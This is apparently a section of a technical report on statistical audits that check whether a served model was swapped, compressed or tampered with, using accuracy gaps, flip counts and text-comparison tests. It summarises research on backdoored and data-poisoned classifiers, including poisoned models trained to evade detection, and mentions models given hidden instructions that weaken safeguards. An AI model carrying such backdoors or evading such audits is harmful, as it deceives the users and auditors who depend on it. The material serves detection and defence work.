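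A larger test set reduces the part of the spread that comes from borderline items. On the CIFAR-10 test set, a comparison with one retrained reference can detect a gap as small as about 0.6 points. With unlimited images of the same kind, it could detect a gap of 0.13 points. More items would help very little with the language model BERT-large. The scores of fine-tuned copies on MRPC, a paraphrase test, had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, and Jordan attributes a standard deviation of 2.08 points to real differences between the models.

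The table applies the formula to the spreads measured on each test set.

| Models | Test | *s* (points) | Detectable gap, one reference (points) | Detectable gap, ten references (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues, 7B models | HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Madaan and colleagues, 7B models | PIQA | 0.39 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Madaan and colleagues, 7B models | ARC-Challenge | 0.87 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
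| Jordan, image classifiers | CIFAR-10 | 0.149 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Jordan, fine-tuned BERT-large | MRPC | 2.24 | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, fine-tuned 35B model | Greek reasoning | 4.4 | 17 | 13 |

Some of the spread on ARC-Challenge may also come from borderline questions. If two of Madaan and colleagues' models disagreed on about 18% of the 1,165 questions, that alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.87 points, even if all ten models had the same true accuracy.

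The real spread in accuracy also depends on the type of test data. For ImageNet classifiers, Jordan estimates it at 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches, which were unlike the training images. A user with retrained references is therefore better off with test items that resemble the training data.

### Mystery shopping with retrained models

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, propose that a consumer protection authority use retrained models to check companies that train models for customers. The authority poses as a customer, supplies the data and the recipe, and receives a trained model. It trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models by the same recipe on its own trusted computers. The poisoned image classifiers have semantic backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by natural images unrelated to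 the task. For example, one model labels pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses.

Berta and colleagues' clean and poisoned models had the same accuracy on clean data, so comparing accuracy would not have separated them. The researchers instead compared the raw scores that two models gave to every possible label. They measured how much these scores differed on each image, then took the standard deviation of the differences across the images. A model's suspicion score was the median of these standard deviations across its comparisons with the clean models. The authority used its own pool of models to choose the threshold for an alarm.

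With ordinary test images, this method correctly classified 26 of 28 CIFAR-10 models. It classified all 28 correctly when the authority requested adversarial training, which makes a model resistant to small, deliberate changes in its inputs. It did worse on other data, correctly classifying 21 of 28 models for face recognition and 20 of 28 for dog breeds. In a harder trial, where some of the poisoned models had been trained to evade the method, it was 74% accurate with ordinary test images and 86% accurate with images generated to expose backdoors.

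A pool of 14 clean models is too small to establish a low false-positive rate, because even if none of them sets off a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 19%. A provider that shortened training to save money could also set off the alarm without planting a backdoor. Berta and colleagues put the cost at about 100 times that of training one model, although the authority can reuse the pool as long as the task stays secret. The method doesn't work if the provider trains on private data, because the authority then can't train its own reference models.

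### Newly drawn items or a fixed benchmark

The margin of error also depends on whether the user wants to know about generalized accuracy or about benchmark accuracy, where the items are fixed and only the models' answers vary. For generalized accuracy, which treats the items as newly drawn from a larger population, Miller's formula gives the measured gap a variance of

(ω² + σ²_A/*K*_A + σ²_B/*K*_B)/*n*.

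The term ω² is there because another draw might contain more questions on which the suspect model does worse. On a fixed benchmark, there is no other draw, so ω² drops out and the variance is

(σ²_A/*K*_A + σ²_B/*K*_B)/*n*.

More attempts per question can make this as small as the user likes. The next table uses the values from Miller's earlier example, ω² = 1/12 and σ² = 1/6 for each model, on a test of 1,000 questions.

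| Attempts per question | Detectable gap, newly drawn items (points) | Detectable gap, fixed benchmark (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 0.5 |

The fixed-benchmark calculation suits the question "is this the same model?" If the suspect model is the reference model and runs with the same settings, both have the same expected score on every question. The choice of questions then can't create a gap between them, so the calculation only needs to account for randomness in the answers. If neither model's answers varied between runs, even one flip would show that something had changed, though it might only be the hardware.

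This calculation requires a stored copy of the original model or access to the original service, because a retrained model has its own expected score on each question. The result applies only to the questions tested. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on a fixed benchmark but not across the wider population of similar questions. A user who wants to know whether the model has become worse at a kind of task therefore needs to include ω².

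### Grouped items and overlooked noise

When the items are a sample, the calculation must also allow for groups of related questions. The design effect described earlier is useful for planning, but it assumes that groups are about the same size and equally correlated. Once the user has results, they can avoid that assumption by using a clustered standard error. For each pair of items in the same group, the user multiplies the two items' deviations from the mean score. The user then adds up these products, counting each pair twice, divides the total by *n*², and adds the result to the ordinary variance to get the clustered variance. A paired test applies the same calculation to the difference scores.

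Miller found that clustered standard errors could be about three times the ordinary ones. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so DROP gives about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, a reading test with 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, clustering raised the standard error by only 10%.

This correction is unnecessary when the user asks only whether two models are the same on a fixed benchmark, as long as each question goes in a separate request so that the randomness in one answer doesn't affect the next.

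The evaluation itself also adds noise. Messing studied tests in which one language model judges another's answers. On 141 responses from a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. In Messing's tests of safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small, so the real uncertainty was about two to three times what was reported. Adding items narrows the reported interval but doesn't reduce the error from the choice of judge or prompt, so the interval misses the true value more often.

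Using the same judge and prompt for both models removes much of this problem. Kaplan points out that a judge's biases cancel in a comparison if they affect both models equally. If the suspect and reference models are the same, the choice of wording can't create a gap. If they differ, some wordings may show a gap that doesn't appear with others, so testing several gives a better estimate of its size.

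## How do small gaps on several datasets become a large evaluation budget?

Detecting a small accuracy gap takes many test items, and testing several datasets, or testing every day, multiplies that number. In one published comparison of language models with their 8-bit copies, an unpaired test would need between 174,000 and 35 million questions per model to detect the differences on one benchmark. The user needs far fewer items if they only want to know whether two models differ on a fixed set of questions, or if a loss affects every dataset so that they can pool the items.

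### Gaps of less than half a point

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared five open language models with copies in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The copies need less memory, so a provider can save money by serving one under the original's name. The table gives the models' and copies' average MMLU scores and the results of the unpaired formula, assuming each measured gap is the true one.

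| Model | Original | FP8 copy | Gap (points) | Items per model | Multiple of MMLU's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.76% | 62.30% | 0.46 | 174,000 | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.12% | 58.70% | 0.42 | 215,000 | 15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.17% | 77.84% | 0.33 | 247,000 | 18 |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.17% | 81.99% | 0.18 | 713,000 | 51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.86% | 71.89% | −0.03 | 35 million | 2,500 |

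For Llama 3 8B, an unpaired test with 80% power needs 7.85 × (0.2337 + 0.2349)/0.0046² ≈ 174,000 questions per model. With all 14,042 MMLU questions, it would detect this gap only about 12% of the time.

Pairing would reduce the number of questions needed, but not by enough. In experiments by Kübler and colleagues, an FP8 copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a similar model, flipped on 7.1% of the questions in MMLU-Pro. At that flip rate, a paired test needs about 26,000 questions to detect a 0.46-point gap, nearly twice as many as MMLU contains.

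These item counts are rough. If the true gap for Llama 3 8B were 0.3 points, the unpaired test would need about 408,000 questions per model. The figure for Gemma 2 9B is too large to be a realistic target, which means the two versions are practically equal on questions of this kind.

### Repeated passes over the same questions

The numbers are far smaller if the user asks only whether the two models differ on MMLU's own questions, because then only the models' answers vary.

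Cai and colleagues measured that variation. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer option, then drew a full set of answers at random 100 times. The standard deviation of the score was 0.18 points for Llama 3 8B and 0.19 for its FP8 copy. If each model goes through the benchmark *K* times, the number of passes needed is

*K* = (*z*(α/2) + *z*(β))² × (*s*_A² + *s*_B²)/δ²,

where *s*_A and *s*_B are the two standard deviations for a single pass. This gives 7.85 × (0.18² + 0.19²)/0.46² ≈ 2.5, so three passes are enough. That is about 42,000 answers per model instead of 174,000, and no new questions. The same calculation gives just over three passes for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, seven for Qwen2 72B and about 250 for Gemma 2 9B.

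The 100 simulated passes are therefore more than enough to detect the gap in four of the five pairs. For Llama 3 8B, the difference between two averages of 100 passes has a standard error of 0.026 points, so the measured gap is almost 18 standard errors. Gemma's gap is only 1.8 standard errors, which is not significant. Cai and colleagues conclude that the copies perform almost indistinguishably from the originals. That is fair for an auditor who can do only one run, but four of the copies do have a different expected score on these questions.

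A user who can see the answer probabilities doesn't need repeated passes, because the average probability of the correct option is the expected score. Access can therefore replace data, but of 11 services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, five returned the probabilities of at least the five most likely next words or word fragments, and four returned none. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured such trade-offs on three other audit tasks. Extra queries and computing power mattered more than deeper access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, but access was decisive for detecting falsified responses.

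The three-pass result does not show that the FP8 copy is worse at new questions. Testing that requires the 174,000 items. The standard deviations also cover only the random choice between answer options, not differences in hardware and software. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services with random word choice switched off, and the outputs never exactly matched those of the same models run on their own machines. A harmless difference of this kind, or a temperature setting that the provider doesn't disclose, could cause a small but significant difference on fixed questions. And because the questions are public, the provider may handle them differently from ordinary requests.

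The other benchmarks in the study have only four runs each, so they are a poor basis for the same calculation. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, the original Llama 3 8B had a standard deviation of 4.70 points. Independent random answers to that many fixed questions can't produce a standard deviation above about 1.3 points, so something else must have changed between runs. The FP8 copy had a standard deviation of 0.00, as if its four runs were identical.

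Even so, the gaps vary widely between benchmarks. The FP8 copy of Llama 3 8B scored 5.2 points lower on MATH (15.24% against 20.43%). If that were the true gap, an unpaired test would need only about 850 questions per model. A user who doesn't know which benchmarks will show the loss therefore has a reason to test several datasets.

### Ten datasets, separately or together

Each extra dataset adds another chance of a false alarm. If two models are identical, the probability of at least one false alarm in ten independent tests at α = 5% is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

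The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. For ten datasets, each test uses α = 0.5%, which raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors. The multiplier rises from 7.85 to (2.807 + 0.842)² = 13.31, so each test needs about 70% more items. Detecting a fall from 90% to 89% then takes 25,015 items per model on each dataset instead of 14,749, or about 250,000 per model across all ten.

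Holm's method gives the same protection and misses slightly fewer real losses. It compares the smallest p-value with α/10, the next smallest with α/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Chandrahas used it for the MMLU ranking described earlier, and stresses that the correction must count every comparison, including unreported ones.

If all ten datasets show the same loss, the user can treat them as one large test set. The unpaired test then needs 14,749 items per model in total, or about 1,475 from each dataset. But if only one dataset is affected, a one-point loss there is only 0.1 points across ten pooled datasets of equal size, which takes 1.4 million items to detect.

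The next table compares the two approaches for a user who wants to know whether anything has changed. It assumes ten equal datasets, a reference accuracy of 90% and an unpaired two-sided test with 80% power.

| Pattern of loss | Ten separate tests with correction, items per dataset | One pooled test, items per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| One point on every dataset | 5,850 | 1,475 |
| One point on a single dataset | 25,015 | 141,907 |

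In the first row, the separate tests need only 5,850 items per dataset because the user has ten chances to find the loss. Each test needs 15% power for an 80% chance that at least one finds it. Pooling still needs only a quarter as many items in that case, but it needs nearly six times as many when the loss falls on one dataset.

### Three ways to combine the results

Kübler and colleagues propose three tests for combining several datasets, all based on the one-sided version of McNemar's test:

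- The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all datasets and tests the totals. It works best when the loss is spread across them.
- The largest-drop test calculates (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*) from each dataset's *b* losses and *c* gains, and takes the largest value. Simulated coin tosses then show how often the largest of several values would be at least that high if nothing had changed. It works best when one dataset is affected.
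- Fisher's method first calculates a p-value *p* for each dataset, then adds the logarithms to get −2 × Σ ln *p*. If no dataset is affected, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per dataset. It is a compromise between the other two tests.

They checked this in simulations with up to 20 datasets of 500 to 10,000 items and a flip rate of 10%. In one scenario, 52% of flips were losses on every dataset, a gap of 0.4 points. In another, 58% of flips were losses on one dataset, a gap of 1.6 points, and the other datasets were unaffected. The pooled test had the most power in the first scenario, and the largest-drop test had the most in the second. Fisher's method ranked between them in both. All three had false-positive rates of about 5% or below.

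A copy of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit integer weights shows how much the three can differ. The p-value for each dataset can be calculated from the published counts of losses and gains.

| Dataset | Questions | Losses | Gains | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 5,761 | 79 | 83 | 0.65 |
| GPQA | 1,192 | 17 | 4 | 0.004 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 30 | 26 | 0.34 |
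| MATH | 5,000 | 303 | 270 | 0.09 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 138 | 163 | 0.93 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 756 | 10 | 3 | 0.046 |
| All | 25,282 | 577 | 549 | 0.21 |

The pooled test shows no significant difference, because the gains on MMLU-Pro offset the losses elsewhere. The largest drop is on GPQA, where (17 − 4)/√21 = 2.84, and the simulated coin tosses reach that value 1.4% of the time. Fisher's sum is 25.3, with a p-value of 0.013. This could be a real loss on GPQA or luck, because Kübler and colleagues tested 17 altered versions. If accuracy had not changed in any of them, Fisher's method would still have about a 20% chance of giving at least one p-value this low.

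The pooled test did best on the same model's 8-bit cache setting, which lost accuracy on the three largest datasets. Its p-value was 0.000017, compared with 0.0009 for the largest drop and 0.0004 for Fisher's method.

The pooled test also gives larger datasets more influence, and MMLU-Pro supplies 48% of the questions here. But the pooled test's result doesn't depend on how the user divides the questions into datasets, whereas splitting MMLU-Pro into its 14 subjects would change the results of the other two tests.

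All three tests detect only losses. To detect a change in either direction, a user can use two-sided p-values in Fisher's method and the largest absolute difference in the largest-drop test. Running all three tests at the 5% level and accepting any significant result could raise the false-positive rate to as much as 15%, so the user should choose one test in advance or lower each threshold to 1.67%.

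### From items to dollars

The cost of an evaluation is

items × passes × models × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

A token is a word or part of a word, and providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and writes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for one of the strongest models of late 2026.

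The number of output tokens affects the cost most. *Claude Opus 5*, a page on the public model-quality tracker AI Stupid Level, reports that the model averages 501 billed output tokens per coding task and about 63,000 per reasoning task. The next table uses similar lengths, plus single-letter multiple-choice answers. It assumes 200 input tokens per item and Fable 5.2's prices, and covers both the suspect and the reference model.

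| Test | Answers from both models | 5 output tokens | 500 output tokens | 63,000 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, one-point gap, 5% flip rate | 7,834 | $14 | $170 | $20,000 |
| Unpaired, one-point gap at 90% accuracy | 29,498 | $53 | $640 | $74,000 |
| Three passes over MMLU | 84,252 | $150 | $1,800 | $210,000 |
| Unpaired, gap of Llama 3 8B (0.46 points) | 348,000 | $630 | $7,500 | $880,000 |
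| Unpaired, gap of Gemma 2 9B (0.03 points) | 71 million | $130,000 | $1.5 million | $180 million |

Small open models like those in Cai and colleagues' study cost much less per token. But the table shows that most users can afford to test for accuracy losses as small as about half a point only if the answers are short, not if they involve long reasoning. A user who saves the reference model's answers pays for that half of the cost only once.

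Many current models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing company, ran Claude Fable 5.1 on the same tests at all five settings. Output ranged from 13.1 million to 143.7 million tokens, and the model's overall score rose from 58 to 66. Lower effort therefore saves money, but a provider that quietly lowered it could produce a gap much larger than those in the MMLU table. At maximum effort, each task cost $3.76 on average, so 14,749 such tasks would cost about $55,000 per model.

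Published costs are similar in size. Artificial Analysis estimated that one run of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, cost about $2,200 for Claude Fable 5. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, a 2026 survey on Hugging Face, reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks in which models act as agents, for example by browsing the web or writing code. At 50% accuracy, an unpaired test for a one-point gap takes 39,237 attempts per model. At the leaderboard's average of $1.84 per attempt, comparing two models would cost about $144,000. The survey also estimates that running every test on the leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

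Large evaluation budgets remain a problem even though token prices have fallen. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running the benchmarks in its dataset has stayed flat or risen, while the price of a given level of performance has dropped.

Researchers have shrunk benchmarks mostly to estimate scores roughly or rank models, rather than to detect small losses. According to the Hugging Face survey, tinyBenchmarks estimates a model's MMLU score from 100 questions with an error of about 2%, and other methods cut the computation for older benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. An error of two points can leave the ranking unchanged when the models are far apart, but it is too large for a test meant to detect a one-point loss. For agent tasks, computation can be cut only by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while preserving the ranking.

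### Testing every day

A provider can change a model at any time, so one test is often not enough. Several public trackers repeat their tests on a schedule. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes one that runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 50 programming tasks every day and combines the results by week and month.

With 50 tasks a day, the tracker can detect only large changes from one day to the next. At 50% accuracy, the unpaired formula gives a minimum detectable effect of about 28 points between two days, or 26 after correcting for the suspect model's lower variance. Comparing two weeks lowers this to about 10.5 points, and comparing two 28-day periods lowers it to 5.3. If the tracker already had an exact baseline, it could detect a fall of about 19 points from a single day's results.

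On Hacker News, someone who appears to run the tracker agreed that the daily intervals were too wide to be very useful, and put the cost of 50 tasks at $100 to $150 a day at API prices. In another thread, a co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark family the tasks come from, recommended running 300 tasks 5 to 10 times a day. At $2 to $3 per task, that would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day. Five runs a day would detect falls of 5.1 points, and ten would detect falls of 3.6.

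A member of the Claude Code team replied in the same thread that a fault in the agent's software appeared on 26 January and the team removed it on 28 January. Two days of testing give 100 results, enough to detect a fall of about 14 points from a baseline known exactly. A two-day fault that caused a smaller fall would usually go unnoticed, however long the tracker had been running.

Daily tests also increase the number of false alarms. At α = 5%, independent daily tests of an unchanged model have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days and would produce about 18 in a year. A Bonferroni correction for 30 days of tests roughly doubles the number of items needed each day. The correction divides α by the total number of tests, which is undefined if testing continues indefinitely.

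Adding each day's results to a running total doesn't avoid the problem. If a user adds an equal batch every day for ten days and tests the total each time at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it keeps growing with each further test.

A sequential test solves this by using a cut-off that remains valid however often the user looks. The statistician Abraham Wald developed such tests in the 1940s. A simple version for paired results works as follows:

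1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Multiply the score by 1.2 for every loss and by 0.8 for every gain. Items on which the models agree leave it unchanged.
3. Report a loss if the score ever reaches 20.

If the models are equally accurate, losses and gains are equally likely, so the score's expected value stays at 1. A score with this property has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, which keeps the false-positive rate at 5% or less for the whole period. If 60% of flips are losses, the score reaches 20 after about 150 flips on average, which is close to the number a one-sided test with a fixed sample size needs for 80% power. At a flip rate of 5%, 150 flips require about 3,000 items.

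The multipliers 1.2 and 0.8 suit a tester who expects 60% of flips to be losses. If the true share is 55% or less, the score does not tend to grow and the test may never report the loss, so a tester who cares about smaller gaps should use multipliers closer to 1. The test also needs either new questions or fresh answers from both models. If the tester keeps comparing new answers with one saved set of the reference model's answers, every question that the reference model got right by luck will keep producing losses.

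AI Stupid Level uses another sequential method, the Page–Hinkley test, which adds up how far each day's result falls below the earlier average, minus a small allowance. It raises an alarm when this total climbs far enough above its lowest point. A lasting decline keeps adding to the total, while ordinary good and bad days mostly cancel out. The tracker runs separate detectors for coding, reasoning and tool use. Each needs ten days of results before it can raise an alarm, and the tool-use detector, whose scores are noisier, must also stay above its threshold for three days in a row.

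Testing Claude Opus 5 in this way costs the tracker $15.93 a day. The 294 daily coding attempts cover only seven tasks, so the result may not apply to other kinds of programming. False alarms also add up across models. With 28 models and three detectors each, even one false alarm per detector per year would mean 84 a year, or more than one a week. Knowing the actual rate requires running the detectors on unchanged models or on simulated results.

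### Faults that affect only some requests

Scheduled tests can also miss a problem that affects only some requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three software faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The faults were accidental, but detecting them poses the same statistical problem as detecting tampering. The first fault sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers when it began on 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

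The loss in overall accuracy is the share of requests affected multiplied by the accuracy loss on those requests. Suppose the model was normally 90% accurate and the fault lowered this by 10 points (Anthropic gives no figure). At first, with 0.8% of requests affected, the overall gap would have been 0.08 points, and an unpaired test would have needed about 2.2 million items per model to detect it. In the worst hour, with 16% affected, the gap would have been 1.6 points and the test would have needed about 5,900 items per model. The share of affected requests grew by a factor of 20, so the number of items needed fell by a factor of nearly 400.

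Even the lower number depends on each test item having an independent chance of reaching a faulty server. But once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. A tester's items could therefore succeed or fail together, and some users had a much worse experience than average. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

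Anthropic writes that its evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints were hard to tell from ordinary variation in feedback, and the company began investigating only when they became more frequent late in the month. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations and plans to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, where a test might reach the same faulty servers as users do.

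## Can clean data reveal tampering without an overall accuracy gap?

Clean data can reveal tampering that leaves overall accuracy unchanged, as long as the tampering changes some of the model's outputs on that data. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, so it can hide a large loss in a small class of items, or losses offset by gains elsewhere. It also doesn't reflect changes in wording or probability that leave a right answer right or a wrong answer wrong. Tests that measure these changes can need fewer than 100 queries where an accuracy test needs thousands, but harmless software differences are more likely to cause false alarms in them.

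### Accuracy by class

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small neural network to recognise six kinds of vehicle from about 9,600 street recordings. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. The untampered network was 87.6% accurate. After Dahme corrupted a small part of the training data, the network labelled an average of 95.7% of trucks as cars across three training runs, but its overall accuracy was still 87.6%.

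If tampering affects only one class, the overall loss can't exceed that class's share of the test data. For trucks, the limit is 2.7 points. A gap limited in this way can still be detectable, although Dahme calls overall accuracy "provably insufficient" for detecting such tampering. An unpaired test would need about 2,550 items per model to detect a fall from 87.6% to 84.9%. For a class with a 1% share, it would need about 17,600.

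The unchanged overall accuracy of 87.6% is a little odd. Dahme reports that the clean network called about 0% of trucks cars. If it had recognised nearly all of them, the tampering should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. Either the clean network already mistook many trucks for other vehicles, or luck in training hid the loss. Overall accuracy can't show which, because a network that always answered "car" would score 84.4%.

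A milder loss shows how much a test by class can save. Suppose a class makes up 3% of the data and its accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. Overall accuracy falls by 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 points, from 87.6% to 87.0%, and an unpaired test needs

7.85 × (0.876 × 0.124 + 0.870 × 0.130)/0.006² ≈ 48,000 items per model.

If the user tests only that class, the formula gives

7.85 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.30)/0.20² ≈ 59 items per model.

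The normal approximation is rough with so few items, and an exact test would need about 70 items. Even a user who can't choose the items will find 59 of that class among about 2,000 random ones. The other 97% add noise to the overall score but contain no information about the loss.

The user rarely knows in advance which class to test. Testing all of them requires the multiple-testing correction described earlier, which changes the number of items needed to detect the same 20-point loss as follows.

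| Classes tested | Items per class, per model | Total items per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 |
| 6 (Dahme's vehicles) | 91 | 546 |
| 57 (MMLU subjects) | 131 | 7,467 |
| 1,000 (ImageNet categories) | 180 | 180,000 |

Correcting for tests on 1,000 classes only about triples the number of items needed per class. Finding enough items for every class is harder. Dahme's percentages correspond to 39 trucks in the test set, which is enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to about 65%, but not a smaller one.

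The affected items may not form a labelled class. They could be trucks recorded in the rain, for example. A user can search for such groups in one half of the data and test the worst one on the other half. That test needs no correction for multiple testing, because it is the only one the user runs on the second half.

Dahme lists per-class accuracy as a check that catches corrupted labels but not backdoors. In the paper's backdoor experiment, however, the network also mislabelled about 95% of trucks without the trigger, so the check would have worked there. It would fail against a backdoor that doesn't reduce accuracy on clean items in any class.

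### Counting flips

When a model's gains and losses on individual questions cancel out, its accuracy stays the same, but each of these changes, called flips, can still be counted. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) compared a model with 27 billion parameters with a 4-bit copy on 31,275 questions. The copy did worse on 436 questions and better on 430, a net loss of six questions, or 0.02 points. If that gap were real, a paired accuracy test would need about 5.9 million questions to detect it. However, the 866 flips are strong evidence of a change if an untampered copy would produce far fewer.

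The number of items a flip test needs therefore depends on how often an honest copy flips. If it never does, a single flip proves that something has changed. The chance of seeing at least one flip in *n* items is

1 − (1 − ψ)ⁿ.

At a flip rate ψ of 1%, a test of 299 items has a 95% chance of showing at least one flip. At 0.5%, the same chance requires 598 items. The test must be large enough to produce about three flips on average, so *n* is roughly 3/ψ.

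If honest copies also flip, the user has to show that the suspect model flips more often. Suppose the honest rate is 1.3%, as in the rerun by Kübler and colleagues, and the suspect's is 2.3%. The unpaired formula gives

7.85 × (0.013 × 0.987 + 0.023 × 0.977)/0.01² ≈ 2,770 items

for each of two comparisons, one between the reference model and a rerun of itself and the other between the reference and suspect models. Reducing the difference between the two rates from 1 point to 0.5 raises the number to about 9,600. The extra flips have to stand out from chance variation in honest flips, so the number of items grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, as it does for accuracy.

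Which calculation applies depends on the serving software. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter model on 3,380 questions. Restarting the model flipped 1.38% of the results, and sending the same questions in a different order flipped 1.72%. The software processes requests in batches, and rounding depends on which requests share a batch. When Rane used software that removes this dependence, every rerun reproduced the original text exactly, but the model ran about 4% slower.

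Storing the model's cache in 8 bits flipped 3.91% of the results. At that rate, testing 76 items gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip. Accuracy fell by only 0.47 points, and a paired accuracy test would need about 13,900 items to detect a drop that small.

Blagojevich and Sunderland also found that harmless variation depends on the software. In their tests, one serving program gave identical results after a restart, while another changed up to 22 of 2,400 decisions. These counts include changes from one wrong answer to another. Their 4-bit copies changed 84 to 139 decisions, more than any harmless difference did. But one 8-bit copy changed only 21, about as many as the 20 changed by restarting a 4-bit copy.

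The honest flip rate can vary from run to run. Rane started the same model three times, and pairs of runs differed on between 25 and 62 of the 3,380 questions. By the simple formula, those two counts are nearly four standard errors apart. When Rane treated one run as the suspect and estimated the honest rate from the other two, which happened to be the closest pair, the test rejected that run even though the model was unchanged. Rane therefore recommends at least three reference runs. This variation also makes the 2,770 items above a minimum.

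### Do flips matter if accuracy holds?

Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should behave like the original, so an evaluation should measure the distance between the two as well as the copy's ability. When they removed layers or individual weights from a 13-billion-parameter model, flips (answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse) rose steadily while accuracy on MMLU barely changed. Compressed models with more flips also tended to give worse answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge. On MMLU, the flip rate had a rank correlation of 0.98 with KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's probabilities are from another's.

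Kübler and colleagues reply that a flip rate has no principled null hypothesis, since even harmless reruns produce flips. A test for lost accuracy has one, because half of all flips should be losses if accuracy hasn't changed. They also show that a fixed limit can fail. Dutta and colleagues treat a flip rate of 5% or more as significant, which would flag the 8-bit floating-point copy described earlier, though it had no measurable loss, and miss the 8-bit integer copy of the 70-billion-parameter model, which lost 0.61 points.

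The objection is convincing if the user wants to know whether the model has become worse, but less so if the user wants to know whether it is the same model, because reruns can supply the missing null hypothesis. With Rane's ordinary software, the 8-bit cache flipped 3.36% of results, 1.65 points more than reordering the questions did (lower 95% limit 1.19 points), while accuracy rose by only 0.13 points. But this comparison requires reruns on the same hardware and software as the suspect model, which API customers rarely have.

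### Comparing whole answers

Flips still reduce each answer to a right-or-wrong mark. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself, which also removes the need for labelled items. Their test works as follows:

1. Send the same prompts to both models several times, with random word choice switched on.
2. Measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character.
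3. Add the average similarity among the reference model's answers to the average among the suspect's, then subtract twice the average similarity between the two models' answers. The result should be close to zero if the models are the same.
4. Calculate a p-value with a permutation test, which here shuffles the answers between the models.

An accuracy test compares models on only one feature of their answers, correctness, so two models can score the same while giving quite different wrong answers.

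With 25 prompts and 10 answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues' text test had a median power of 77% against compressed copies and copies with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in their choice of words. By comparison, an unpaired accuracy test with 250 answers per model can reliably detect only losses of about 12 percentage points or more from a starting accuracy of 50%. Gao and colleagues also applied their test to 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models and flagged 11, for less than $1 per audit.

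Cai and colleagues later got weaker results when they tried the test on 8-bit copies, which are only mildly compressed. For smaller models, the test's power was below 20% and usually near the 5% false-positive rate. For larger models, it fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the answers came from the copy.

The rank-based uniformity test is more sensitive to some changes, but the user needs the reference model's weights. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 ordinary prompts to the suspect model once each and generate 100 answers to each prompt with the reference model. They then rank all possible tokens at each position in an answer by their probability under the reference model, with the most likely token first. The answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so less likely tokens raise the score.

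The next step is to find where the suspect's score ranks among the 100 reference scores for the same prompt. If the models are the same, the suspect's score is equally likely to take any rank, so the 100 positions should be spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test for uniformity, checks whether they are.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from an altered model from 0 to 100% and averaged the power over that range. Both tests used 100 suspect answers.

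| Altered model | Rank-based test | Model equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 5% | 9% |

Neither test is useful against the 8-bit copies. The rank-based test did much better, at 86% to 90%, against models given hidden instructions that weaken their safeguards.

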